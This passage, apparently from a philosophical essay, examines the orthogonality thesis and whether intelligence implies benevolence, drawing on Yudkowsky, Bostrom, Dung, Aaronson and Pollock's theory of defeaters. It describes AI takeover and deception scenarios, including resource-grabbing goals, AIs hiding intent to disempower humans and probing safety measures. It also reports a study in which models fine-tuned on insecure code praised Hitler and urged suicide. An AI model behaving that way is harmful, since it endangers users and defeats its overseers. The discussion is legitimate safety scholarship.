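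Byrnes also objected that the post overstates how many experts argue straight from orthogonality to the conclusion that alignment is hard. Cooper replied that the post makes no claim about experts. Its concern is with the non-experts who make up most of the effective altruism movement and decide where to donate, whom to fund and which careers to recommend. Byrnes doubted that many non-experts rest the whole case for AI safety on orthogonality either. In his view, it is "one little ingredient" of the argument. He listed what popular authors actually write about:

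- Stuart Russell, Brian Christian and Bostrom write about instrumental convergence, Goodhart's law (a measure tends to stop tracking what we want once someone optimizes for it), or both.
- Ajeya Cotra writes about "inner misalignment", in which training produces a system with a different goal from the one the trainers were rewarding.
- Toby Ord compares the arrival of advanced AI to that of a second intelligent species.
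- Sam Harris discusses arms races and how easily a small error in specifying human values could ruin the outcome.

Byrnes said he couldn't recall seeing anyone claim, even as a rare opinion, that orthogonality is *the* reason to work on AI safety. But one commenter said that before reading the post, they had thought the thesis was the main reason researchers were concerned. Another said the word "orthogonality" had left them with a vague idea of zero correlation that they had never examined.

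So Byrnes and Cooper agree about the logic but disagree about how many people get it wrong, which nobody has measured well. A few confirmed cases are enough to justify Cooper's advice to use the term sparingly, but they don't show that the case for AI safety depends on the mistake.

### Caplan and Yudkowsky

An exchange on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog in March 2016 is a good test, because it involves the thesis's best-known advocate and a skeptic who accepted it at once. Caplan had challenged people who fear one disaster much more than others to explain what makes that one so compelling. Yudkowsky replied with four statements about unfriendly AI and asked which of them Caplan denied. Caplan answered each in turn:

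| Yudkowsky's statement | Caplan's answer |
|---|---|
| Orthogonality: intelligence can serve any compact goal, AIs are not "automatically nice", and moral internalism is false. | Agrees that AIs are not automatically nice. Finds the rest too full of jargon to judge, but assumes it means roughly the same. |
| Instrumental convergence: a paperclip maximizer doesn't need to hate people to harm them, because it can use their atoms. | Agrees. |
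| Rapid capability gain: AIs may become much more capable very quickly. | Disagrees "at least in spirit". |
| Together, these make unfriendly AI a critical problem. | Disagrees. |

Caplan was wrong to assume that everything in the first row means the same thing. The claim that AIs are not automatically nice is close to the weak thesis, and few people would deny it, but philosophers dispute whether moral internalism is false. Yudkowsky had put both claims under the same heading, so a critic could agree to the heading without noticing the disputed claim.

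Caplan called the last statement, "not automatically nice", a "flimsy reason to worry". He asked what creature, group or species is automatically nice, and said that humanity certainly isn't. For the conclusion to follow, he wrote, Yudkowsky needed to replace the orthogonality thesis with a claim like "AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice." This is the simplest form of the charge that a bare possibility doesn't show how likely something is, and Caplan's replacement premise would answer it.

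Caplan found the replacement premise plausible, but only because he thought many governments would create un-nice AIs on purpose. That prospect didn't frighten him more than the un-nice governments that already exist. He was even slightly reassured by the idea of AIs having a greater role in nuclear politics, given how large a part human error and passion have played there. Two readers objected that he had overlooked accidents. One pointed out that the instrumental convergence claim, which Caplan had accepted, seems to imply that people could easily make a dangerous AI without meaning to. The other had repaired software bugs that corrupted files and hard drives, and found it strange to discount the possibility that an AI program would have a bug.

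Caplan made the same complaint about rapid capability gain. He said that there is literally a "possibility" of Yudkowsky's scenarios in every scenario, and he wished Yudkowsky had given an unconditional probability with a time frame. In a comment under Caplan's reply, Yudkowsky conceded that "'possibility' doesn't mean anything and only probabilities matter". This principle applies equally to claims about goals.

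Yudkowsky didn't supply the probability, though. He said that the timing of advanced AI is the hardest part to forecast, and that his own plans seemed to assume between 8 and 40 years. He did commit to one prediction, that he would be "pretty shocked" if life was still going on as we know it two years after an AI could pass for human in an hour of unrestricted testing. He then asked Caplan why the replacement premise didn't worry him, and whether he thought that a paperclip maximizer smarter than people wouldn't be dangerous, that such machines would never become much smarter than people, or that nobody would build one except on purpose. A commenter on Cooper's post later regretted that Caplan never answered. It's a pity, because the last option is the one that matters for the likelihood of harmful goals, and Caplan's remark about governments suggests he would have chosen it.

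Six years later, another commenter on Cooper's post used Yudkowsky's four statements as the prime example of the fallacy. He wrote that they show AI will not necessarily have good goals, but are entirely compatible with good goals being easy to achieve and everyone trying to achieve them, since nobody wants to die. Someone else pointed out that the quotation stopped too early. Immediately after the four statements, Yudkowsky had written that there were "further reasons" why the problem might be hard to solve, rather than solvable with moderate effort. The critic replied that he hadn't seen that part.

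The further reasons are four more points, this time about difficulty:

- A rocket puts far more stress on its parts than a bridge does, so a bridge-builder's normal level of care isn't enough to keep it from exploding. Superhuman intelligence would similarly strain methods that work for weaker systems.
- Engineers can't go and repair a space probe on its way to Neptune. If the mechanism for correcting a superhuman AI is itself faulty, they may not be able to fix the AI either.
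- As in cryptography, a mistake may leave the designers facing an intelligent opponent that is searching for holes in their safety measures.
- Developers' immediate incentives reward them for making today's systems work, and don't force them to solve the harder long-term problem.

With these included, Yudkowsky's argument doesn't go straight from possibility to probability. In the car comparison, a car without brakes is dangerous by default, so brakes are a critical problem for anyone who designs cars. We can't infer from this how many cars lack brakes, and in fact almost none do, because brakes are easy to make and everybody wants them. Yudkowsky's original four statements are like the claim that cars without brakes are dangerous, and his four further points are reasons to think that brakes for a superintelligence will be hard to make.

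Yudkowsky also lists what he would have to learn if AI turned out well. He might have been wrong about moral internalism, the problem might have been far easier than it looks, people might have begun to treat it very differently, or safe methods for weaker systems might have carried over surprisingly well. Only the first of these concerns orthogonality.

Only the last of Yudkowsky's four statements overreaches. In it, he writes that a general AI "by default does things we regard as harmful", which is much stronger than "not automatically nice". One of Cooper's commenters defends this step by combining orthogonality with instrumental convergence. If almost any goal is possible, and almost any goal leads an agent to grab resources, then a *random* AI is probably harmful. The argument is right about a random AI, but the word "random" reintroduces the assumption that developers' choices make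 little difference. Yudkowsky gives his reasons for that assumption in the part of his reply that his critic hadn't read.

### Does *Superintelligence* make the mistake?

Nora Belrose's version of the charge is the most serious, because it is about the book that introduced many people to the subject. In a LessWrong discussion, Belrose wrote that the most straightforward reading of chapters 7 and 8 of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is "just a possibility-therefore-probability fallacy". Chapter 7 presents the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, and chapter 8 asks whether the default outcome is doom. Belrose added that the orthogonality thesis is so weak that Bostrom would have had little need to mention it if he weren't committing the fallacy. Belrose considered this a damning fault in a book that changed many people's careers, including Belrose's own.

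Another participant in the discussion replied by quoting the passage where Bostrom uses the thesis to argue for danger. Bostrom writes that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share values such as benevolence, scientific curiosity or a taste for refined culture, and says he will consider later whether people could deliberately build one that does. He then says that a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi is "no less possible" and would be "technically a lot easier" to build. He concludes that, unless people make a special effort, the first superintelligence may have a "random or reductionistic" goal of this kind.

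The participant reads the passage as making two separate claims. Orthogonality removes an assumption, and the claim that simple goals are easier to build is meant to show which goals are likely. He disagrees with the second claim but says it isn't the fallacy. He still thinks Bostrom is partly to blame for any misunderstanding, because Bostrom could have named the fallacy and rejected it.

Bostrom's wording supports this reading. If he had written only that a pi-calculating superintelligence is "no less possible" and concluded that we may well get one, Belrose would be right. But he also wrote that building one is "technically a lot easier," and how easy something is to build affects how likely people are to build it. His conclusion also applies only absent a special effort. Belrose asks why Bostrom mentions the thesis at all, and Bostrom gives his reason in the same passage, where he wants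 to stop readers from assuming benevolence.

Belrose's criticism is stronger when it concerns the effect of the chapter as a whole. A page later, Bostrom concludes that the first superintelligence "could easily have non-anthropomorphic final goals". Orthogonality supports "could", but "easily" depends on the claim about simple goals, which the passage makes in only a few words. A reader who remembers the thesis because of its distinctive name, but forgets the aside about what is easier to build, will think that orthogonality made harmful goals likely.

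Even careful readers strengthen the thesis when they restate it. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's central argument, Betz (2017) states the orthogonality thesis as the claim that cognitive abilities are "largely independent" of goals and don't determine them. Bostrom's own formulation is about which abilities and goals "could in principle" go together. Betz's wording better fits the book's conclusion that catastrophe is a plausible *default* outcome, because a claim about bare possibility is much weaker than a claim about defaults. But readers could easily mistake "largely independent" for Cooper's independence claim.

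Jessica Taylor, another AI researcher, says the main ambiguity in Bostrom's sentence is in the words "could in principle". She writes that there may be an agent for every combination of intelligence and goal, but some combinations are much more natural and statistically likely than others. Someone who holds that view accepts the weak thesis but can still think that intelligence is excellent evidence about goals.

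### An opponent who accepts the weak thesis

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 LessWrong post by lumpenspace, starts from this kind of view. Lumpenspace grants "entirely" that a genius paperclip maximizer exists somewhere in the space of possible minds, and calls this *logical* orthogonality. The post disputes *empirical* orthogonality, the claim that arbitrary, stupid goals would remain a plausible end point after realistic training, competition and self-modification. Lumpenspace writes that the paperclip maximizer was first used to illustrate that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values, and that people now also use it to slip in the assumption that such a goal would be stable.

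The argument against empirical orthogonality, which draws on the philosopher Nick Land, is that competition should eventually favor agents that value intelligence for its own sake. A paperclip maximizer is at a disadvantage because it has to keep its concept of a paperclip intact while its understanding of the world changes completely, resist changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, and hold off rivals that pursue intelligence and power directly. The post offers humans as weak evidence. Evolution gave people an urge to explore the next valley, and as their understanding grew, that urge became one to map the radiation left over from the early universe.

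A commenter objected that students don't usually change their taste in art after a course in quantum mechanics, even though it overturns their picture of reality. The reply was that a college course doesn't make anyone orders of magnitude smarter. The author concedes that the strongest objection is that an AI with a stupid goal might need to win only once, because it could then suppress any further competition. The author answers that keeping such power would require ever more intelligence. That may be true, but it wouldn't help people who had already lost control of the world.

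The post lists observations that would count against it, such as increasingly capable models that keep pursuing their literal training targets even as their understanding of the world changes in major ways. The weak thesis makes no such predictions, because even if every AI ever built came to love intelligence above all else, it would still be possible in principle to build one that loved paperclips.

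The post attacks orthogonality, but its author doesn't claim that intelligent machines will be nice, and tells one commenter that the post isn't arguing that peaceful coexistence is likely. An AI that wanted only to become more intelligent could need the same matter and energy as a paperclip maximizer, so a person could accept the whole argument and be just as worried about human survival.

Much of the discussion below the post was about whether anyone holds the view it attacks. One commenter asked, "Who says this?" and said that both the weak and the strong thesis are about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design from scratch. He called it "trivially false" that every goal is equally likely to arise through competition. Another pointed out that the difficulty of keeping a goal stable as a mind changes is a central reason AI safety researchers think alignment is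 hard, so they could hardly have overlooked it. The second commenter accepted that there is a significant risk of a superintelligence with a worthless goal, but said that this claim depends on "a stack of additional arguments" and not on orthogonality.

The author's evidence that people draw too much from the thesis was weak. The author cited the first of Cooper's polls, in which 14 of 16 people chose "no relationship" or close to it, but not the second, which pointed the other way. The author also cited a forum article that describes the thesis as the idea that each level of intelligence is "compatible with" each objective, which is just the weak thesis. A participant who sympathized with the author said that people often answer "but orthogonality thesis!" when someone suggests that an AI would adopt a complex and interesting goal. That would be a misuse, since the thesis doesn't show that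 the suggestion is unlikely, but the participant couldn't easily give a specific case when asked.

The author was also inconsistent about which claim he or she was rejecting. At the start of the post, the author rejects the claim that we *should expect* a self-improving intelligence to keep a crude goal from its training. In an edit, the author says it would be great if nobody thought a superintelligence *can* keep an arbitrarily stupid goal. A commenter asked, "Well, which one is it?" An argument that such goals are unlikely to last doesn't show that they are impossible, and the author had already conceded that they are possible. Another participant suggested reserving the name "orthogonality thesis" for the claim about possibility, consistently calling the claim about what will happen "empirical orthogonality", and collecting one or two real examples of people who confuse the two.

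## Whether anyone believes that intelligence brings benevolence

The weak thesis would also be trivial if nobody disputed it. Caplan (2016) agreed at once that AIs are not "automatically nice", and lumpenspace granted that a genius paperclip maximizer is possible. But some people do expect a superintelligent machine to be good, for one of three reasons:

- **Necessity:** great intelligence guarantees good goals.
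- **Tendency:** smarter minds usually have better goals, so a far smarter mind probably would too.
- **Design:** developers will make the machine good.

Only the view that intelligence necessarily brings benevolence contradicts the weak thesis. Someone who thinks intelligence merely tends to bring benevolence can accept that a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer is possible and still think it very unlikely. Someone who expects AI to be benevolent because people will design it that way probably accepts the thesis already, since nobody would need to design good goals into a machine that was bound to acquire them.

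### The argument from moral realism

The main argument for necessity has three premises:

1. There are objective moral truths. (This is **moral realism**.)
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it. (This is moral internalism.)
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right.

These premises make up Häggström's Tall Order. Dung argues against the conclusion but says the premises are reasonably popular. He cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which 65 percent of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism. The survey didn't ask about moral skepticism, which would undermine premise 2, but Dung says skepticism plays only a minor role in current debates.

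If belief in realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27 percent of these specialists would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the actual share is probably lower. Many internalists also hold a weaker view than premise 3. They think that moral judgments motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other desires can outweigh the motivation. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal, and its desire for paperclips might be stronger than its moral motivation.

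A 2023 forum post, *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, defends an argument of this kind. Its author puts the chance that the thesis is true near 50 percent and the chance that AI will end humanity at about 8 percent. The argument starts from Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The author claims that if the man were fully rational, he would realize that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. Similarly, the author expects that a machine ten million times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would realize that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

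The author gives moral realism an 85 percent chance of being true, then adds a "wager" that if realism is false, nothing matters, so it wouldn't be bad if everyone died. The author gives the wager even odds, which leaves a 7.5 percent chance that realism is false and the wager fails (0.15 × 0.5). But whether human extinction would be bad has no effect on what a machine would want, so the chance that premise 1 is false is still 15 percent.

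To support premise 2, the author compares moral truths with mathematical ones. A machine that could take over the world would surely know calculus and know that there can't be married bachelors. If it can discover these truths, which aren't facts about the natural world, the author sees no reason why it couldn't discover moral truths too. The author thinks expecting a machine to reason well about means but not about ends is like expecting it to reason well about everything except black holes.

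A commenter doubted the comparison, because false moral views don't seem incoherent in the way that false mathematical views may be. He pictured all possible beliefs as a spider web with clusters, each a consistent set of views. On this picture, reasoning moves a thinker towards a nearby cluster, but nothing marks the true one, so a thinker who starts in the wrong part of the web may never reach it. The author replied that besides making beliefs consistent, reasoning lets people grasp deep new truths. The post doesn't resolve this disagreement about what reasoning is.

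The Tuesday example is also a problem for premise 3. As another commenter pointed out, Parfit's man isn't ignorant of anything. Parfit stipulates that he knows how much the pain will hurt, that he will be the one suffering, and that "Tuesday" is only a label on a calendar. If his preference is irrational, then someone can know all the relevant facts, plan perfectly and still want something absurd. The author could answer that a superintelligence would also be rational in the fuller sense of wanting what is worth wanting, but that assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

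In reply to a third commenter, the author agreed that one *could* have the Tuesday preference "in theory", and claimed only that a very rational agent would not. The author also dismisses the point that we can easily imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer. We can just as easily imagine a brilliant reasoner who is wrong only about evolution, the author says, but we should still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution. This comparison is a good point about how likely such machines are, but it doesn't show that they are impossible. So even this critic seems to reject the thesis only if "intelligence" includes responding to good reasons, and otherwise disputes how likely bad goals are.

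### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Another argument connects intelligence to morality without assuming moral realism. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that people learn to respond to a situation's moral and non-moral features together, and that each kind of learning depends on the other. His evidence includes research on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If machines learn the same way, a highly intelligent one would normally respond to moral features, and removing that responsiveness would damage the rest of its intelligence. Railton is describing a tendency and doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

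In a 2024 article in *Analysis*, Dung replies that critics who link intelligence to moral thinking confuse moral understanding with moral motivation. His example is a paperclip maximizer that writes excellent ethics papers. It understands morality but is not motivated by it, so it has no motive to change its goal.

People sometimes change their final goals, and Dung offers two explanations of why machines might not. One is that the human equivalent of a machine's final goal is a basic drive, like the drive for food or oxygen, which people don't revise. This isn't very convincing, since hunger strikers regularly put a political cause ahead of food. The other is that the final goals of many current AI systems come from the rewards their developers choose, not from the systems' own reasoning, and this may not be true of humans.

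The distinction between understanding and motivation is a good answer to anyone who infers good goals from good moral reasoning. It is a weaker answer to Railton, because responding to someone's suffering may include caring about it. Dung says that critics of the thesis need to show that a machine must have particular goals to learn particular abilities. On this reading, Railton is suggesting that it must, and Dung's open question about rewards allows for that possibility.

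Dung's reply to the argument from moral realism is stronger. He grants premise 3 in its strictest form, on which a sincere moral judgment always motivates the person who makes it. He then considers amoralists, people who can teach moral philosophy and give excellent ethical advice but feel no motivation to act on it. Strict internalists usually allow that such people exist, but deny that they are making genuine moral judgments when they use the word "ought".

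Internalism understood in this way is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, and it doesn't imply that a superintelligence will be motivated to act morally. It might say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone to make paperclips. Strict internalists would say that the superintelligence never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting".

This moves the difficulty from premise 3 to premise 2. If discovering a moral truth means being able to state it, explain it and apply it to new cases, a superintelligence could probably do that, but internalism doesn't imply that it would then act well. Internalism does apply if discovery means making a judgment that motivates, but intelligence may not be enough to make such a judgment. To rescue the argument, a moral realist would have to show that understanding morality causes any intelligent mind to care about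 it. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, points to a Kantian tradition that comes close to this, in which more rational or intelligent beings understand better what is moral and are also better able to act on it.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

The clearest example of someone who believed that intelligence necessarily brings benevolence is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known advocate of the orthogonality thesis. In December 1996, a member of a mailing list wrote that a superintelligence need not have sophisticated values, and suggested fixing certain values permanently in it. Yudkowsky (1996) replied in capital letters that this line of thought was the greatest known danger to humanity. He thought a superintelligence would be ethical because it could override its emotions. In his view, a permanent goal of protecting humans would interfere with the ethics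 it would otherwise adopt, and probably with its ability to deduce the meaning of life.

He had a similar argument two years later with Nick Bostrom, who wrote that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". Bostrom said that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and that a mind might recognize what is good without being motivated to do it. He wanted designers to build in strong moral drives. Fourteen years before the paper that gave the orthogonality thesis its standard wording, Bostrom was already using the idea to answer someone who disagreed with it.

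Yudkowsky (1998) called Bostrom's proposal "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if the designers chose the wrong values, or if two of the values conflicted. An overly rigid definition of "human", for example, might lead a machine to keep people alive forever in misery. He preferred a machine that looked for correct answers, and he hoped that errors in its original design would cancel out as it searched. He accepted that there would be "a REAL problem" if superintelligences weren't bound by morality, but he saw no way to find out "short of trying it".

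Yudkowsky was already worried about giving a powerful machine slightly wrong values, which is now a central concern of AI safety. But he thought at the time that it would be safe to leave the choice of values to the machine instead.

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, a later essay about his mistakes, Yudkowsky reconstructs the argument he used in 1997 to show that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do:

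1. Life may or may not have a meaning.
2. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, so this possibility can't affect which action is best.
3. So we should act as if life has a meaning, even though we don't know what it is.
4. Humans probably can't work out the answer, so we need a superintelligence to do it.

The second step is a claim about expected value. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, and let V(*A*) be how good action *A* is if it does. The expected value of *A* is then *p* × V(*A*) + (1 − *p*) × 0. The last term is zero for every action, so only the first term can make one action better than another.

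Yudkowsky also answered people who feared that the machine would wipe out humanity. He argued that if doing so was right, they had no grounds for complaint, and if nothing was right or wrong, building the machine wasn't wrong. He left out a third possibility, that wiping out humanity is wrong and the machine does it anyway. According to the weak thesis, such a machine is possible.

He explains in *My Childhood Death Spiral* why he overlooked this. He had used his own intelligence to work out his code of ethics, so when someone told him that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he thought they were in denial. He reasoned that nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee, and concluded that superintelligence would "necessarily imply supermorality". But the chimpanzee example shows only that sophisticated ethics *requires*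 intelligence, and a creature could have that intelligence without being ethical.

Yudkowsky's plans fitted these beliefs. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) told readers that humanity's role was "to become or create our successors". That September, in *Dreams of Transcendence*, he wrote that he wanted "to serve the ultimate good". *The Plan to Singularity*, his plan for creating greater-than-human intelligence, had a target date of 2010 and a section on why 2005 would be better. By 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI*, he was treating benevolence as something designers had to build in.

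The main example in the LessWrong post that answers Belrose's charge of triviality is a person who, without the orthogonality thesis, might rush to build AI because they believe it would discover the meaning of life and then achieve it. Yudkowsky once believed this, and reasoning about orthogonality and related topics changed his mind.

Several commenters replied that one can reject Yudkowsky's early argument without the thesis. One added that the thesis could even be a reason to rush to build AI. If an AI can have any goal, people "just" need to build one with the goal of improving the world, and the thesis doesn't imply that this would be hard. Another pointed out that the early argument never ruled out that the meaning of life is to make paperclips.

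The post's author thought this last point helped the case for the thesis. If we replace "achieve the meaning of life" with "turn the world into paperclips", the argument is just as valid, and its conclusion is obviously terrible. But people will notice this only if they take the possibility of a paperclip-making superintelligence seriously.

Yudkowsky's own list of his mistakes partly supports the commenters, because one can spot several of the mistakes without the orthogonality thesis. He says that his calculation would have worked equally well if every outcome were worth 100 instead of zero, that he never defined "intelligence" or "meaning" rigorously, and that he was much harder on other people's arguments than on his own. But he also lists a mistake closely related to the thesis. He had assumed, without saying so, that people use "right" to mean whatever would compel any mind to act.

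Yudkowsky had another reason to hurry. In December 1999, he wrote that the purpose of AI was to end human history "before it gets ugly", and gave nanotechnological warfare as an example. Someone who feared such a war enough might rush to build a superintelligence even after accepting that it could turn out badly. So the example shows that an influential person rejected the weak thesis and made plans on that basis, but not that the thesis was the only thing that could have changed his plans.

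### Do smarter minds tend to be better?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues mainly that intelligence tends to bring benevolence. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, which he wrote during a year of safety work at OpenAI, he rejects the orthogonality thesis "in its practically-relevant version". He argues that anyone who accepts that version can't regard education, knowledge and enlightenment as "instruments for moral betterment", which is how he regards them.

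Aaronson says he believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", a play on "orthogonal", which means "at right angles". If two variables are drawn as arrows, their correlation can be represented as the cosine of the angle between them, so a right angle means a correlation of zero and an angle of 80 degrees means about 0.17. Aaronson grants that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as there are people with IQs of 180 who have mastered philosophy and now care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence from good goals to that degree.

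His evidence comes from history. He credits education with widening people's empathy and helping to abolish slavery and emancipate women. He also describes the Second World War as a huge test of the orthogonality thesis. He says that most Nazis with doctorates were second-rate scholars, with a few exceptions such as the physicist Werner Heisenberg, and that the Allies attracted many of the best scientists partly because their side was more moral.

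The wartime example is weak. Many of the scientists Aaronson names were Jewish, so they had good reason to oppose Hitler whether or not intelligence had made them more moral. The point about education is better, but a commenter on *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* doubted that college makes students more ethical and said the idea was worth testing. Education could also improve people's behavior without changing their final goals. A man who supports slavery because he has false beliefs about the enslaved may change his mind when he learns the facts, but only if he already cares about human suffering. A paperclip maximizer has no such concern, so learning the same facts would not give it that reason to change.

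A participant in another online discussion cited crime statistics showing that people with higher IQs tend to commit fewer crimes and be less violent, and suggested that a superintelligence might be gentler still. Someone replied that large rockets tend to be safer than small ones, but nobody should build a rocket a hundred times larger than any before it and assume that it will be the safest of all. The first participant answered that large rockets are safer because people spend more on testing them, and that no similar explanation seems to work for brains.

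Intelligence and good behavior may be correlated in people. But intelligent people often have better legal ways of getting what they want and more to lose by going to prison. If this explains much of the correlation, it gives little reason to expect good behavior from an intelligent machine that nobody could punish.

Two works from 2026 base their arguments on how current AI systems behave. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen says that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, don't separate knowledge from values. They learn both from human writing, in which people usually condemn murder and theft. Asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is...", a model will almost certainly choose a word such as "wrong". Heylighen adds that models seem to get better at moral reasoning as their general reasoning improves. If someone asked a very intelligent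 model to design a paperclip factory, he puts the probability that it would suggest human flesh as a raw material at zero.

He also makes a more general argument, which comes closer to a claim of necessity. A game of chess with 60 turns and about 30 possible moves at each turn has roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves, more than there are particles in the universe. The real world offers even more possibilities, so an intelligent agent needs values to decide which deserve attention. This makes it plausible that an intelligent machine needs more than one simple goal. But a burglar also needs to know what deserves attention in a house, so the argument doesn't show that the machine's values would be good.

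Thorstad asked a language model whether it would consider infecting every living human with tumors to speed up its research. The model refused and gave the correct moral reasons. He concludes that we can't assume a superintelligence would have a primitive understanding of morality. That seems right, but Dung's distinction applies here too, since a good answer is evidence that the model understands morality and only indirect evidence that it is motivated by it. Thorstad himself points out that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have no reason to announce it.

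In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write computer code with security flaws. With no further training, the same models praised Hitler and urged users to kill themselves. These models had also learned from human writing, but the little extra training they received was enough to change how they behaved, so Heylighen's "zero" is too confident.

### Leaving it to the designers

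In *The Evil Vector*, Aaronson calls this result the most surprising and important discovery so far in AI alignment. Different kinds of good and bad behavior seem to be so closely connected inside the models that training on one shifts them all. He finds this reassuring, since it suggests a good AI may be easier to build than people had thought, though an evil one may be too. He says it would be an overstatement to call the result evidence for moral realism, since the models are presumably just picking up what people generally regard as good and evil.

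This argument is about what developers can design, not how models tend to turn out. If developers can move a model towards good or evil without changing its intelligence, then its goals depend on what the developers do. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss the same experiment in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*. They call it a minor positive update and think it mostly shows that relatively weak AIs may be more useful than they had expected.

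In 2003, Bostrom wrote that if ethics is a matter of thinking well, a superintelligence could easily surpass humans at it, but that its designers would still have to specify its original motivations. A commenter on Aaronson's first post similarly wrote that evolution gave humans their drives and engineers will give AIs theirs, so "it will be our own fault" if an AI values paperclips above everything else. He found it hard to believe that a catastrophe could happen entirely by accident, without any bad intentions.

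Heylighen also relies on design. He argues that natural selection made animals selfish because they had to compete for resources, whereas people select AI systems for usefulness. He therefore expects AI to be submissive, and worries more about chatbots that flatter users and encourage their delusions. His claim is about what developers and customers reward, and it is compatible with the weak thesis.

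### How common is the presumption?

The PhilPapers figures measure support for two premises of one argument, among specialists who may never have applied those premises to machines. They don't show how many people think a superintelligence would be good. Anecdotes show that some people start out with that presumption. One LessWrong user recalled talking to about a dozen people who asked why such a smart machine wouldn't realize that killing humans is wrong, or wouldn't understand what its makers had meant. The second question is about understanding instructions, so some of these people may not have been assuming benevolence.

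Another user had stopped reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* because the idea of a superintelligent machine that wanted to turn everyone into paperclips seemed ridiculous. They later watched a video by Robert Miles explaining the orthogonality thesis, which was new to them, and "radically" increased their estimate of the risk from AI.

*Architectural Wisdom* was still arguing against the presumption in 2026. It gives the name "intelligence-completeness thesis" to the view that wisdom is just what a sufficiently intelligent system does. It introduces this view as something "a reader could argue", which isn't evidence that many readers do. It replies that intelligence pursues a goal while wisdom governs the pursuit, and that orthogonality would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. But someone who thinks intelligence does imply wisdom would agree that orthogonality is false, so this reply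 can't persuade anyone who holds the view.

The LessWrong post about Belrose suggests that nobody in Yudkowsky's circles wants to make his early argument any more, and that this is due to his promotion of the orthogonality thesis. If so, the thesis may seem trivial to people there partly because they have already been persuaded of it.

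## Whether a possibility claim can undercut the presumption of benevolence

People who expect a superintelligence to be good may think that intelligence guarantees good goals, that it usually brings them, or that developers will build them in. The weak thesis claims only that high intelligence can go with bad goals. Whether this undercuts someone's expectation depends on which of these reasons they have for it. Philosophers have drawn distinctions about how evidence loses its force that help settle the question.

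### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Most good reasoning doesn't guarantee its conclusion. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock gives the example of confidently expecting his keys to fall when he drops them, because things usually do, although a tornado could carry them off. Philosophers call reasons like this *defeasible*: they justify a conclusion, but further information can remove that justification. The term comes from law, where a contract that meets all the ordinary conditions may still be void because of fraud.

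Information that takes away the justification is a **defeater**, and Pollock distinguishes two kinds. A **rebutting defeater** is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. Suppose someone has seen many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. A black swan in Australia rebuts that conclusion, and so does the word of an ornithologist, Herbert, that some swans aren't white.

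An **undercutting defeater** is a reason to doubt that the grounds support the conclusion. Suppose a reliable friend now warns that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert's word is no longer strong evidence, but the friend has provided no evidence about swans, so Herbert could still be right.

In the standard example, an object looks red, which is normally a good reason to believe it is red. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) imagines learning that red lights are shining on the object, and that red lights can make things look red when they are not. It is then unreasonable to infer that the object is red. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, a visitor to a factory sees red-looking widgets on an assembly line, and the superintendent explains that red lights are shining on them to reveal hairline cracks. The visitor loses her reason for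 thinking the widgets are red, but doesn't gain a reason for thinking they are some other color.

### Why the possibility of red light isn't enough

Pollock's defeater combines two claims, that red lights are shining on this object and that red lights *can* make things look red when they aren't. The second is a claim about possibility. The visitor presumably knew it before she entered the factory, and she still trusted her eyes, as she should have. Colored light is always possible, so if the possibility alone were a defeater, nobody could ever learn an object's color by looking.

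She should stop relying on how the widgets look only if she has some reason to think that the light in this factory is red, or may well be. She doesn't have to be certain. It would be enough for the superintendent to say that half the assembly lines had red lights and that he couldn't remember which.

One common definition of an undercutter makes this easy to miss. McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, adopts Pollock and Joseph Cruz's short version, on which an undercutter is a reason to think that the grounds do not guarantee the conclusion "in the circumstances". The weak thesis implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, so a defender might argue that it undercuts every inference from intelligence to good goals.

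The definition can't mean that, because a defeasible reason never strictly guarantees its conclusion. On this reading, every defeasible reason would be undercut from the start, including Pollock's reason for expecting his keys to fall. The words "in the circumstances" are essential, because dropping the keys practically guarantees that they will fall in a calm room but not in a tornado. The philosopher Scott Sturgeon's rival account of undercutting is clearer on this point. One of its conditions, as McGrath states it, is that the person must believe that the source of the belief is unreliable in the circumstances, or "has a good chance of being" so.

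Sturgeon also thinks that a belief can be undercut only if the person who holds it has beliefs about where it came from. McGrath argues that this is wrong for beliefs people infer from other beliefs, though he agrees that Pollock's account has trouble with beliefs that aren't inferred. People infer the presumption of benevolence from other beliefs, so Pollock's account should work for it.

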